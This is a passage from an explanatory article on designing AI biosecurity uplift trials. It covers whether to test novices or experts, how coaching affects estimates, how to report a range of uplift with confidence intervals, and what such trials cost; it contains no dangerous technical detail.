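But a group that recruits a virologist has a virologist whether or not it uses AI, so the right comparison is with the coached control group. In the invented example, that comparison gave an uplift of 1.75, not 3.5. Recruiting is also risky for the attackers, because anyone they approach might go to the police.

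Shared prompts are different because they are free and available to everyone. If a good set of prompts for a harmless laboratory technique is already on a public website, a novice could find it, so giving it to the AI group wouldn't overstate the help available. Prompts that the researchers wrote for the exact task in the trial would overstate it.

### Should trials test skilled users instead?

Some critics think the debate about training novices focuses on the wrong people. They argue that people who already know biology ask better questions and notice bad answers, so they will benefit from a new model long before beginners do. A company that waits for a trial to find novice uplift would get its warning late. The critics also point out that past attackers had expertise, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the senior biodefence researcher who probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.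 On this view, the most dangerous user is someone with some training who is stuck because of one or two gaps in their knowledge that a model could fill.

Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might be more likely to be uplifted. The newspaper also says Anthropic found that PhD-level experts using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. However, every protocol still contained critical errors that would make it fail in a real experiment.

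One reply to the critics is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. That would be about 300 of the 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 or so with doctorates in biology. For experts to pose as much total risk as novices, each would have to be about 1,500 times as dangerous. That could be true if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, and a skilled attacker could also do more damage per attempt. The calculation assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to be malicious, but nobody knows whether they are.

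Experts may also gain less from AI because they need less help. If 50% finish a task without AI and 60% finish with it, the risk ratio is only 1.2, but the 10-point gain is larger than the one novices made after a half-day course in the invented example. A threshold of twofold uplift could never detect a problem among people who already succeed more than half the time, because their success rate can't double. Companies testing experts need a threshold based on the difference in success rates or on the success rate with AI.

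Measuring experts' uplift is also difficult because experts differ from each other far more than novices do. A researcher three years out of a doctorate and a professor with 20 years of virology both count as experts. Critics have proposed giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results. This removes differences between people, but the first task can affect performance on the second. Randomly assigning about 100 experts to two groups would avoid that problem, but it may not be possible to recruit that many. METR recommends piloting designs for expert uplift now.

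The critics are right that a novice trial can give a late warning, but that is a reason to test skilled users as well as novices. METR points out that Hong and colleagues' trial settled a long-running disagreement about how well novices do in a laboratory, which makes future results easier to interpret. A heavily coached novice is also a rough stand-in for a more skilled user, because the coach provides some of the knowledge that the skilled user already has, though the novice still lacks hands-on practice. Torres says that the field has no good data on whether AI helps people with laboratory experience or "AI power users" more, so we don't know whether it is better for a coach to teach biology or skill with AI.

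### Reporting a range

No single amount of preparation is right for every attacker, so a trial can include two AI groups, one with light training and one with heavy coaching, and report both results. In the invented example, the estimate would range from 1.8 with the half-day course to 3.5 with live coaching. The range shows how much the estimate depends on preparation, and its two ends support different conclusions.

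If the lightly trained group more than doubles its success rate, the company can be fairly sure the model crosses the threshold on this task, because most attackers would be at least as well prepared. If the group stays below the threshold, the company still can't rule out that people with months of practice would do much better.

If even the heavily coached group stays below the threshold, the model is unlikely to double the success of novices with less help. If the group exceeds the threshold, that doesn't show the model is dangerous, because the coaching may be the reason.

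| Lightly trained group | Heavily coached group | Conclusion about this model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Twofold uplift is unlikely for novices, even with expert help |
| Above | Above | Even poorly prepared novices gain enough to cause concern |
| Below | Above | Undecided: find out how much the coaches contributed |
| Above | Below | Either chance, or coaching that did harm |

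Coaching can make participants perform worse. The prompting overview that Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave to consultants may have hurt their performance on the brand task. A heavily coached group is therefore only likely to mark the upper end of the range.

When the threshold falls between the two results, as it does in the invented example, the company needs more information. A coached control group would show how much of the 35% came from the coaches. A group with 40 hours of practice and no coach would show what novices can do once they have learned the tools. If the company can't test either group before the release date, the cautious choice is to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

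The range from 1.8 to 3.5 reflects the difference in training, and a report should not present it as a confidence interval. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 3.7 with light training and from about 1.8 to 6.7 with coaching. Both intervals include the threshold of 2, so neither result would be enough to tell whether the true uplift is above or below it.

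A trial may need more people than expected to rule out a twofold uplift. If 10% of both the control group and the coached group succeed, the model appears to have no effect, but with 100 people in each group the confidence interval for the uplift would still reach 2.3. Lowering the top of the interval to 2 would take about 145 people in each group, or more if success is rarer than 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to say in advance which benchmark scores would "rule in" a dangerous ability and which would "rule out" one. A company running an uplift trial could set similar thresholds for each group. For example, it could promise to add safeguards if the lightly trained group's uplift exceeds twofold, and to treat the model as safe on this task only if the coached group's whole confidence interval is below twofold. Otherwise, it could decide after seeing the results that participants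 had received too much or too little coaching.

Even a carefully reported range applies only to the models, tasks and participants in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration and stating what further evidence would support broader conclusions. Even if a coached group stays below the threshold, next year's model, better tools or people with more laboratory experience could still be dangerous.

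Coaching a whole group is also expensive. With one coach for every five people, a group of 100 would need 20 coaches, who would work a total of 3,120 hours in a trial as long as Hong and colleagues'. METR says the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of talented staff, especially operations managers, and virologists would be even harder to find than funding. Long trials also tend to fall behind model releases. Four new leading models came out in the six months it took to publish Hong and colleagues' results, according to the Hindustan Times.

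A company that can run only one AI group before a release should usually coach it heavily. If a large enough group still gains too little to cross the threshold, the company doesn't need to test a less prepared one. If the group does cross the threshold, the company can add safeguards straight away, then run the lightly trained group and the coached control group to find out whether the safeguards were needed.
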